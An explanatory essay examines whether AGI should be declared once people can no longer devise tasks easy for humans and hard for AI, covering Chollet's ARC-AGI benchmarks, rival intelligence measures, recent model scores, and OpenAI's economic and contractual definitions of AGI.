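# Should AGI be declared once people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for them and hard for AI?

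## What does Chollet's criterion say, and how would anyone know it was met?

In December 2024 the AI researcher François Chollet wrote that people will know artificial general intelligence (AGI) is here once nobody can create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". AGI usually means a machine whose intelligence is as broad as a person's, unlike a program that only plays chess or only reads X-rays. Researchers and companies disagree about what the term means beyond that. Chollet's easy-task criterion is one attempt to say when AGI has arrived.

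The sentence comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a post about o3, an OpenAI model built to reason at length before answering. o3 had just come close to human scores on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet called the result a breakthrough but declined to call o3 AGI, because it failed some puzzles that people find very easy and early tests suggested that it would do badly on the next version of the benchmark. He reasoned that as long as he could keep making such tests without drawing on expert knowledge, the machine lacked something that people have.

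### Why easy tasks?

Chollet's criterion relies on tasks that anyone can do, which may look like a low bar when AI systems pass examinations in law and medicine. His reasons for using such tasks predate the criterion. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task reveals little about a machine's intelligence, because developers can produce that skill by giving a program enough examples of the task or writing enough knowledge of it into the code. The program will then perform well even if it is helpless at everything else, and its score reflects the developer's budget and ingenuity. Skill is a better guide to intelligence in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have a general capacity to learn. Garry Kasparov would remain a formidable opponent if the rules of chess changed, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him, would be useless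 until engineers reworked it.

Chollet therefore proposed to measure skill-acquisition efficiency: how much skill a system gains at new tasks for a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience. An interviewee in Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel* put it more simply, as the ability to learn new things. Leaving out the terms that weigh different possible courses of training, Chollet's formula comes to this:

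$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of}\left[\text{value of the skill} \times \frac{\text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}\right]$$

Every quantity in the fraction is measured relative to the length of the shortest program that performs the task to the required standard. Priors are the part of that program that the system contains before it starts. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives while learning, so repeating what it has already learned adds nothing. Generalization difficulty is how much a system would need to add to the shortest program that does best on the training examples to handle the situations that come afterwards. If the test merely repeats the training, this difficulty is zero, and the task adds nothing to the score however well the system does.

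Suppose two systems reach the same standard at a new card game with a generalization difficulty of 0.6. The first started with a tenth of the solution and needed experience worth another two tenths, so it scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. Engineers wrote nine tenths of the solution into the second, which then needed experience worth three tenths, so it scores 0.6 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.5. On Chollet's measure, the system that had less help is four times as intelligent, even though both play equally well.

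Nobody knows how to measure how much of a solution a large AI model already contains. ARC-AGI is designed to avoid this problem by using tasks that rely only on Core Knowledge priors, which in the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's theory are basic notions that people have at birth or pick up very early. For example, objects persist and collide, a shape has an inside and an outside, and some things move with a purpose. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains that a puzzle in written English would disadvantage any machine not trained on English text and any person who doesn't know the language. If the priors are few and everybody has them, a difference in results more closely reflects a difference in efficiency.

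In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply to Chollet in dialogue form, one speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" is just skill-acquisition efficiency, but grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. That seems fair, since a test of learning efficiency can be a good test of something important without testing everything the word "intelligence" covers.

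### A measure without people in it

The best-known formal rival to Chollet's theory makes no reference to human beings. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) takes intelligence to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and makes the range as wide as mathematics allows:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with the total reward in each capped at 1. V is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Legg and Hutter justify giving simple environments more weight by Occam's razor, the principle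 of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions but rejects this appeal to simplicity.

Deep Blue scores badly on both Legg and Hutter's measure and Chollet's. On Legg and Hutter's, it ranks below a crude program that keeps a table of which action paid off after which observation, because the crude program has some success in nearly every environment and Deep Blue in only one. The measures differ in how they treat what an agent starts with. Legg and Hutter considered building limits on resources into the definition and judged the idea "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Their measure rewards an agent for learning quickly once it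 is inside an environment, but does not penalize it for prior knowledge. A program containing a good handwritten strategy for each of the ten thousand simplest environments would therefore score well on universal intelligence. In Chollet's formula, those strategies would go into the denominator and lower the score.

Neither measure can be computed exactly, because both depend on the length of a shortest program (Kolmogorov complexity), which no procedure can find in every case. Legg and Hutter's measure also requires a sum over infinitely many environments, and Chollet's requires an average over all the ways a system might have been trained. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated universal intelligence by drawing environment programs at random, discarding those that ran too long and averaging the agent's rewards in the rest. They warned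 that the choice of programming language can change the result. In a language built around lists, for example, environments with list-like structure have short programs and so get more weight.

Universal intelligence bases its scale on program length, which has no fixed relation to what people find easy. A machine could therefore score higher on it than anyone alive and still fail a puzzle that a child solves. The easy-task criterion bases its scale on people instead, which ARC Prize justifies by calling the human mind the "only existence proof of general intelligence".

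### Is the criterion a definition?

The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that Chollet co-founded and that now runs the benchmarks, defines AGI differently from the December 2024 sentence. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's report on its third benchmark, counts a system as AGI if it can learn any skill that people can learn and is no less efficient than they are at learning it.

A system that met this definition would not automatically meet the criterion. Tying a shoelace is easy for adults because they practised as children, and a machine that learned exactly as fast as a child would still fumble its first attempts. People could keep devising easy tasks of this sort, which the machine would fail until it had practised them. Restricting tasks to Core Knowledge priors removes most such cases, so it makes a system that meets the definition more likely to meet the criterion, as well as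 making the contest fair.

The inference from the criterion to the definition looks even weaker. Much of what people can learn is hard, such as surgery or a new branch of mathematics. A system might do everything a passer-by can do in ten minutes and still need a thousand times as much practice as a student to master algebraic geometry. Success at easy tasks can also be expensive. At its most expensive setting, o3 used thousands of dollars' worth of computing per puzzle, while the foundation had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

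Chollet wrote about *creating* tasks, which brings the two closer. Developers can prepare a system for any existing list of tasks, but they cannot easily prepare it for tasks nobody has thought of yet. If a system keeps passing new easy tasks the first time it sees them, the most likely explanation is that it learns efficiently. This inference holds only if the new tasks are really unlike the old ones. The foundation believes that developers of recent models, intentionally or not, trained them on such a dense sample of ARC-style puzzles that the models had little left to work out.

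Chollet's phrasing ("You'll know") suggests that he meant the criterion as a sign for recognising AGI and left the definition to the theory. He also used it to argue the reverse, giving o3's failures on easy tasks as a reason to think that o3 was not AGI. But in his 2019 paper he treats general intelligence as a spectrum, always relative to some range of tasks, so there is no obvious point at which AGI arrives. The criterion sets that point at the moment when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for them and hard for AI.

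### The trouble with proving that no task exists

The criterion is met if no task is both easy for regular people and hard for AI. One such task is enough to show that it hasn't been met, but failing to find one, even after many attempts, doesn't prove that none exists.

Statistics can help a little. If a system passes 300 easy tasks drawn at random, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such tasks is below about 1%, because a system with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). In general, when a system passes every task, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of tasks. That is a respectable result, but it leaves room for many failures. In a stock of a million easy tasks, a system with a 1% failure rate would get ten thousand wrong. If the true rate were one in a thousand, the system would pass all 300 sampled tasks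 about 74% of the time.

The calculation also needs a population to draw from, and there is no agreed catalogue of all the tasks that people find easy. People trying to embarrass an AI also pick tasks deliberately, not at random. If it miscounts some overlapping shapes, they make twenty more puzzles with overlapping shapes. Such a search can find in an afternoon failures that random sampling would miss for years, so a long and determined search that finds nothing is better evidence than 300 random passes. But it doesn't give a percentage, because nobody can say what share of the easy tasks the searchers covered.

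In practice, "impossible" has to mean something like "people who tried seriously couldn't find a task that is easy for humans and hard for AI". The result therefore depends on how hard they tried, for how long and with what incentive, and the criterion specifies none of these.

### What counts as easy, as hard and as a task

The foundation has had to decide what "easy" means each time it built a benchmark, and its decisions have varied.

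| Benchmark | Human check before a task counted | Typical human time |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Two people tried the private tasks, scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved all | About 30 seconds a task |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Two to ten members of the public tried each task, and at least two solved it | About 300 seconds a task |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two finished every level | Median of 8.1 minutes for a successful attempt at a game |

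*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on the 2025 competition, describes the checks on the first two versions, and *ARC-AGI-3* gives the times and the rule for the games. The earliest check was narrower, since in 2019 Chollet relied on three people with high IQs. The December 2024 post is also inconsistent about which people count. Just before the sentence about "regular humans", Chollet predicted that a "smart human" would score above 95% on ARC-AGI-2.

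The rule for ARC-AGI-3 is the most generous. A game can enter the benchmark as easy for humans even if eight of ten testers fail to finish it. If only one person in ten could finish some game, two or more of ten random testers would still do so about 26% of the time, so a few games that hard could get through by luck. The foundation reports that six or more people finished many of the games. The testers were members of the public in San Francisco, who had no instructions and no second attempt, but had an incentive to try because they were paid $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game solved. The human score of 100% that ARC Prize (2026) announced at the launch means that somebody on the panel could finish each game. We can infer little from it about how many of the games one ordinary person would finish. Such a loose standard makes the easy-task criterion harder to meet,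 because it lets in tasks that most people fail. If nine of ten testers had to finish a task, fewer tasks would be eligible and they would run out sooner.

"Hard" is just as ambiguous. If it means that no AI ever solves the task, a single lucky success disqualifies an example. If it means that an AI sometimes slips, the criterion may never be met, and people would fail it too, since the two testers of ARC-AGI-1 each missed two or three tasks in a hundred. The sensible reading is that a task is hard when the AI succeeds clearly less often than people do under the same conditions. Somebody still has to choose those conditions, and the choice can change the result. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness (the software around a model that decides what it sees, remembers and can use) and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

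The foundation has since come to treat slowness as a kind of failure. ARC Prize (2025) wrote of things that are easy or fast for humans and hard or slow for AI. Later that year, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) adopted action efficiency, which compares how many moves an AI and a person need to finish an unfamiliar game. For each level, the scorers divide the human number of moves by the AI's and square the result, so an AI that takes 100 moves where a person takes 10 gets 1%. The AI therefore gets almost no credit for a level that, on a plain reading of "hard", it solved. The human figure comes only from people who completed the level, which makes the comparison even stricter.

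Physical tasks such as folding a shirt or finding the light switch in a strange room are easy for regular people, and nothing in Chollet's sentence excludes them. ARC-AGI does exclude them in practice. Its games are turn-based because the designers wanted to test reasoning without also testing perception and reflexes. One can defend that choice on Chollet's own theory, since human dexterity depends on a body and years of practice that a computer program has never had. But the foundation's definition refers to *any* skill a human can acquire, which on its face includes manual skills. Anyone who declares that the criterion has been met will have to say whether it included physical tasks performed by robots.

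It also matters who devises the tasks. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation set up its own game studio and tested 414 candidate games on 486 people to arrive at a benchmark of 135. Thinking of new games was often harder than programming them. If only a professional studio with hundreds of paid testers can still find a gap between people and machines, the gap is much narrower than when anyone could find one easily, but the criterion is unmet in both cases. And a studio that finds no gap may just have run out of ideas. Chollet's sentence also doesn't specify whether an AI may devise tasks on people's behalf, which is now a practical question. The likely devisers aren't neutral either, since the foundation exists to find the remaining gap and AI companies have an incentive to report that there is none.

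### Moving the goalposts

Critics have long complained that tests like these let sceptics put off AGI forever. Alan Turing proposed the imitation game in 1950 to avoid arguing over definitions. A machine counts as intelligent if judges conversing by text cannot tell it from a person. Legg and Hutter collected the objections to this test. A giant table of prepared answers could pass without any intelligence, and an intelligent machine could fail unless it hid its speed at arithmetic and faked typing errors. The verdict also depends on the judges, one of whom took a human for a machine, believing that no person could know so much about Shakespeare. Chollet likewise objected that the test relies on judges who have no clear definition of what they are measuring.

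Despite this criticism, the easy-task criterion resembles Turing's game. In both, people probe a machine for a difference from themselves, one good probe can settle the matter, and the outcome depends on how clever the questioners are. The criterion improves on the game by counting only tasks that people find easier, so a machine doesn't have to hide what it does better than they do.

Observers have also described an "AI effect", in which an ability stops counting as intelligence once a machine has it. The historian Pamela McCorduck noted that each time somebody got a computer to do something like play good checkers, critics said that it wasn't thinking. Chollet accepts that this happens and thinks the critics have a point. Observers had assumed that a machine could play chess only if it had the general ability that a person needs to learn chess, and they were proved wrong when somebody built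 a machine that played without it. On this view, people were mistaken about what chess measured, but they hadn't changed what they wanted to measure.

ARC-AGI now faces the same charge of moving the goalposts. Semafor introduced ARC-AGI-3 under the headline *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, when the best models scored below 1%. Within months GPT-6 Astra had nearly completed it, and the foundation announced that it was not claiming that AGI had arrived. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses independent parties in general of pushing AGI's goalposts further out.

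The foundation replies that the benchmarks were never the goal. Chollet wrote in the o3 post that ARC-AGI is "not an acid test for AGI", and the foundation says it attached a similar warning to ARC-AGI-3 at its launch. The criterion has stayed the same since December 2024, and each benchmark is another attempt to produce tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. When a benchmark is saturated (the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them), its tasks are no longer hard for AI, and the criterion is met only if no one can devise new ones that are.

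The reply is sound as a reading of Chollet's sentence, but the sentence's terms have been applied differently over time. The typical time that people need for an "easy" task rose from 30 seconds to five minutes and then to about eight, although the eight-minute tasks are games with several levels, each of which takes far less time. Inefficiency began to count as a way of failing only in 2025. ARC Prize is now considering how to test for open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own successors. Such tests may fall outside the criterion altogether, because few regular people would find either of those easy. An AI that failed one might fall short of ARC Prize's definition of AGI, but it would not have failed a task that is easy for people, which is what Chollet's sentence asks for.

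## Have people run out of tasks that are easy for them and hard for AI?

AI has now solved almost every game in the ARC Prize Foundation's newest benchmark of tasks that people find easy. It still fails some easy tasks from other sources, and most of the known failures involve looking at pictures.

### o3 and the grid puzzles

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle might give three examples, each with a "before" grid and an "after" grid. The "before" grids show green shapes scattered over a black background. In the "after" grids, every L-shaped piece has turned blue and every U-shaped piece pink, whatever its size or orientation. The solver must then colour the green shapes in a new grid by the same rule. Most people see the rule quickly, but the language model GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024.

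Then ARC Prize tested o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles. When the system made six attempts at each puzzle and picked one answer, it scored 75.7% at about $26 a puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, using 172 times the computing power, it scored 87.5% at about $4,560 a puzzle. Chollet concluded that o3 could adapt to tasks that were new to it, which no GPT model had done, and that making the older models bigger could not have produced this result.

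Critics raised three objections, about o3's training, its cost and the puzzles it still failed. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 300 of the 400 public training puzzles. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024), in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, wrote that she had liked ARC because a solver was supposed to need hardly any practice on such puzzles, only a few examples of each one, and little computation. She wondered how well o3 would have done without the practice. Chollet had published the training puzzles for developers to use, so training on them wasn't cheating. But on his own theory, experience counts against a system's intelligence, and a person needs almost none to solve these puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested an o3 that hadn't been trained on the puzzles, and the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version, so we can't tell from the published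 scores how much the 300 puzzles helped.

Even at its most expensive setting, o3 could not solve about 9% of the public evaluation puzzles, which people find straightforward. These failures are harder to dismiss than the cost, which matters less than the headlines suggested. Mitchell thought that more than a thousand attempts per puzzle defeated the purpose of the test, but the extra computing power added only 12 points to a score that was already 15 times GPT-4o's.

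### Does solving the puzzles take abstraction?

Mitchell also asked whether o3 solved the puzzles in the intended way. She recalled a neural network that DeepMind had trained to play the video game Breakout. It scored very highly, but it played dramatically worse when researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels. It had apparently learned which move to make for each arrangement of pixels, without any concept of a paddle or a ball. A program could similarly solve an ARC puzzle by finding a rule that happens to give the right answer on one grid.

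Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Mitchell built ConceptARC in 2023 to check for this. It sorts simple ARC-style puzzles under 16 concepts, such as inside and outside, with ten puzzles for each. A solver that has grasped a concept should get nearly all of the puzzles for it right. People got about nine answers in ten right, while GPT-4 got about a third right, even with an improved prompt.

Mitchell's group later gave ConceptARC to reasoning models, including o3, and checked both their answers and the rules they stated. When the models received the grids as text, some matched people's accuracy, but their rules relied on superficial shortcuts far more often than people's rules did. When they received the grids as pictures, their accuracy fell sharply, although they often stated the right rule but failed to apply it. Scoring only the answers can therefore overestimate a model's ability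 when it reads the grids as text and underestimate it when it sees them as pictures.

The foundation's belief that developers had trained models on masses of ARC-style puzzles rests partly on an observation reported in *ARC-AGI-3*. Models receive the puzzles as arrays of digits, each standing for a colour. While working on one, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. Those numbers match ARC's colour key, but the prompt had mentioned neither the key nor ARC, so the model's training data almost certainly included ARC material. This doesn't show that Google deliberately trained it on the puzzles, since people have discussed ARC online for years. But doing so would be easy, because a developer can have a model invent and solve millions of puzzles, check the solutions with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that worked.

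### Games without instructions

The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to make such preparation harder. It published only 25 of the 135 games, and gave the hidden ones different mechanics and made them more difficult. Each game is played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but isn't told what the controls do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures. In later levels, players have to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

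To see how action efficiency turns into a score for a whole game, suppose that the game has five levels and the human baseline for each is 10 moves. An AI finishes the first two levels in 10 moves each and the next two in 20 each, and then fails the last. Twice the human number of moves earns a quarter of the credit, so its level scores are 1, 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. The levels carry weights of 1 to 5, which makes the last and hardest count most:

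$$\frac{1(1) + 2(1) + 3(0.25) + 4(0.25) + 5(0)}{1+2+3+4+5} = \frac{4.75}{15} \approx 32\%$$

The AI completed four of the five levels but scored less than a third of the marks. If it had played those four at human speed, it would have scored 10/15, or 67%, the most anyone can get without finishing the last level. Testers also stop an AI once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level.

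A system can therefore succeed at a good deal and still score low, but the scores at the launch in March 2026 were too low for much success. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led with 0.5%. A player that finished only the first level of every five-level game, at human speed, would score 1/15, or about 7%. The first level is a tutorial, which players sometimes pass by luck.

### GPT-6 Astra and the two harnesses

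By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. OpenAI's harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the record when a game gets long.

In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) pointed out that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than its 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard harness. Constantin also corrected a widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large jump.

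The headline about the harness goes too far, though. Some harnesses do include human insight into the games. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three of the public games, and it raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% in one variant of another game but left it at 0% in a different game. OpenAI's harness, which helped Astra across 55 hidden games, keeps the model's earlier reasoning, and this adds no information about the rules. The people in the foundation's tests could also remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard harness, and will publish both scores from now on. For the easy-task criterion, the higher score seems the relevant one, because the question is whether the games are hard for AI, and they are easy for an AI that people can use.

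The ARC-AGI-3 games are easier for Astra than for most people. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts by members of the public at the 25 published games, which are easier than the rest. Players finished the game in only 145 of those attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one of the games completed it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did. Astra, at maximum effort in OpenAI's harness, used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels.

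Once the best models work out how a game operates, they need about as many moves as people do. The foundation had expected that even an AI able to finish the games would need many more, because it would have to explore more. Astra's notes give some idea of how it keeps its move count low. For each game, it invented a shorthand to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make in what order.

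Astra costs much more than people do. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while the foundation paid people roughly $13 per attempt. The foundation's definition of AGI includes human efficiency but doesn't specify whether to measure it in moves, money, energy or time. Astra meets that standard if efficiency is measured in moves, but not if it is measured in money.

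ARC Prize called the result a step change in a post that Chollet reviewed before publication. It said it still would not call Astra AGI because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and so lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. This description is fair, but it was equally true before any model could play the games, which is why the foundation gave its warning at the launch.

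The foundation's ideas for the next test include a benchmark of open-ended innovation, which could still use tasks that are easy for people. Regular people innovate in small ways all the time, for example when they invent a game for a bored child or mend a bag with whatever is in the drawer. But such a benchmark would be hard to mark. A program can check whether a player has finished a level, but not whether a made-up game is fun, and using human judges would bring back the weaknesses of Turing's test.

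### The easy questions that AI still gets wrong

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tests AI models on everyday questions that people find easy. The researchers wrote new questions modelled on mistakes that people had shared on social media after new models came out. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. A question had to be simple to explain, solvable without expertise, and so easy that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. It qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam's 544 questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants.

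The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then required a model to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. On that measure the five averaged 85.8%, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

This drop is smaller than it would be if the models' errors were random. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of single answers right, and a model that erred at random at that rate would get 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time (0.978^16). GPT-6.2 Astra did so for 92.4% of families, so its errors must be concentrated in a small number of them. It is reliable on most easy questions and unreliable on a few kinds, which are what someone applying Chollet's criterion would look for. But the five best models could solve every family at least some of the time.

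Whether people would do better is less clear. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below all of the top five models. Even that figure probably overstates how well people do, because DeepMind kept an original question only if at least three of its four raters had answered it correctly. There is no human score for 16 right answers in a row, and a fair one would be hard to get because people remember a question they have just answered. If a task is hard for AI only when AI does clearly worse than people under the same conditions, the exam as a whole is no longer hard for AI, though some of its questions may be.

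Models have closed a gap like this before. People used to do much better than AI on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about everyday situations, but the best models now roughly match its human baseline.

Most of what remains easy for people and hard for AI involves visual perception. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to it, although only 58% of the questions include a picture. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

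These failures count under Chollet's criterion, which makes no exception for vision. One could object that poor eyesight is not poor intelligence, and ARC-AGI-3 was designed to keep perception from affecting the results. But the failures also include trouble telling objects apart and seeing how they are arranged in space, and these abilities are among the Core Knowledge priors that ARC assumes every test-taker has.

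A much wider gap appears in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of the judgements people make about a scene at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two others or who holds authority in a room. People passed 93.1% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, which had nearly completed ARC-AGI-3, passed 53.6% at maximum reasoning effort. Part of the gap may come from the marking, because human annotators wrote the standards for a good answer, and people tend to agree with each other about who looks in charge. Such agreement can't explain errors about whether a car fits. Unless the marking accounts for most of the 40-point difference, there are still classes of task that are easy for ordinary people and hard for the best models.

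DeepMind has also invited the public to submit more everyday questions that current models get wrong, until 15 December 2026. Winners get a share of $50,000 in merchandise from Kaggle, the Google-owned site that hosts the exam. This comes close to testing Chollet's criterion, since it rewards many people for trying to create easy tasks that defeat AI. But each winning question would also need to be tested on people to confirm that they find it easy, because the exam's own raters got about one answer in eleven wrong on questions DeepMind had chosen for being easy.

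## What do economic, contractual and autonomy definitions of AGI require?

OpenAI's best-known definition of AGI, from its 2018 Charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because this definition concerns work, an AI's ability to see at a glance that a car fits between two others matters much less under it than under Chollet's criterion.

### What counts as "most", and who has to be outperformed?

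The Charter doesn't specify how to measure "most". Suppose office work makes up 40% of the hours worked in a country but 60% of the wages. An AI that outperformed people at all office work and nothing else would outperform them at most work measured by wages, but not by hours. Counting occupations or individual tasks could also change the answer.

Whether AI outperforms people at "most" work also depends on the date used to define that work. In 1800 most people worked on the land, and farm machinery now does much of that work far better than people can. People don't consider combine harvesters a step towards AGI, partly because a driver steers them and partly because workers moved on to other jobs. The same could happen with AI. When AI makes one kind of work cheap, that work accounts for a smaller share of spending, and work that still needs people accounts for a larger share. AI could therefore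 keep overtaking people at existing jobs without ever reaching "most" work, unless someone fixes the list of work in advance.

"Outperform" could mean doing better than the average worker or the best one, and the Charter doesn't specify whether cost counts. An AI that prepares tax returns slightly worse than an accountant, at a hundredth of the price, might take over the accountant's work without outperforming the accountant. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra plays the ARC-AGI-3 games better than most people, but at far greater cost.

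"Outperform" could mean that AI must actually do the work or only that it must be able to. The plain meaning suggests ability, so a law that reserves medicine for licensed doctors couldn't postpone AGI. But economic statistics don't measure ability, so somebody would have to test AI on samples of real work and decide which samples are fair, a problem benchmark designers already have. If AI must actually do the work, the statistics would be enough, and they don't show AI doing anywhere near most paid work. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on why people still hesitate to call GPT-6 AGI, cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to add staff. It also reports that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations is 19% lower than expected, which would be a serious effect on young workers.

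Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to defining AGI by economic value. She told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and asked why it should set the threshold for general intelligence. Her objection is strong if the Charter is meant to define intelligence. A parent looking after a child needs the same intelligence as a paid nanny doing the same work, but only the nanny's work has a price. The definition is easier to defend as a marker of when AI would transform society, because machines that could do most paid work would change nearly everyone's life whether or not they were intelligent in Chollet's sense. OpenAI has also used a second definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't refer to money but also doesn't specify which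 humans the systems must be smarter than, or at what.

AI could meet either the Charter's definition or the easy-task criterion without meeting the other. The Charter refers to plural "systems", so ten thousand specialised programs, each doing one job without supervision, could arguably meet its definition, even though every one of them might fail at a new puzzle that a child can solve. A machine with the abilities of an untrained adult would pass any test made of easy tasks, but it would not meet the Charter's definition because it would do worse than professionals at work such as surgery, law and plumbing.

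### OpenAI's levels and Altman's answers

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its staff a five-level scale of AI progress. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) describes Level 1 as chatbots, Level 2 as human-level problem solving, Level 3 as agents that can take actions, Level 4 as AI that can aid invention and Level 5 as AI that can do the work of an entire organization. OpenAI put itself at Level 1, close to Level 2. Goldman noted that the scale did not mention AGI, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether AGI belonged at Level 4, at Level 5 or beyond.

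OpenAI's models have since reached Level 4 on any ordinary reading. In August 2026 the company announced that an internal model had solved ten open mathematical problems, and published proofs that a computer can check. Level 5 looks further off. Huxiu describes a small San Francisco shop that an AI ran alone. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved leave too readily and lost $62,000 in four months. One shop proves little, but it illustrates how a system can help with research mathematics and still manage a business badly.

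Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has given many different answers about whether AGI is here. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by August he was saying the term wasn't useful, as Goldman (2025) recounts in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*. He told Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI or come very close. A few days later, according to *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, he said this was "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI still needed many medium-sized breakthroughs. In July 2026 he said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", the point at which AI surpasses humans (Fortune, 2026).

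A month later he told TIME that OpenAI had not quite reached AGI but would have an internal system by the end of 2026 that he would be willing to call AGI. Huxiu, which relays the interview, adds that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, estimated at about the same time that the company was 80% of the way there. Then, on the Sources podcast, Altman called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", and said it was "sort of" here or at least close.

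Some of this is ordinary revision as the models improved. But it is hard to find one definition under which AI had surpassed humans in July and was not quite AGI in August. Altman could have applied the Charter's wording and said which kinds of work were still missing, but he didn't in these statements. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, agreed with him that AGI is a marketing term, but told Information Age that OpenAI still needs to "achieve" it to keep raising money.

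### When AGI was a contract term

For nearly seven years, OpenAI's business with Microsoft also depended on what counted as AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the arrangement through the companies' announcements. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Under OpenAI's published rules, its board would determine when the company had attained AGI. Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover AGI.

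The clause was meant to protect OpenAI's mission. It let Microsoft profit from everything up to AGI, but not from AGI itself, which was seen as too important for one company to own. However, OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had been reached, even though OpenAI was a party to the contract. The board could declare AGI early, and Microsoft would lose technology it had paid billions to help develop, or it could never declare AGI, and the clause would have no effect.

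Under a 2023 agreement, AGI would reportedly count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems had the ability to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Information reported this in December 2024, citing documents that OpenAI had given investors. Even with a dollar threshold, someone would still have had to forecast what a system could earn, because the test was the *ability* to generate the profits.

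In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition and the process hadn't changed.

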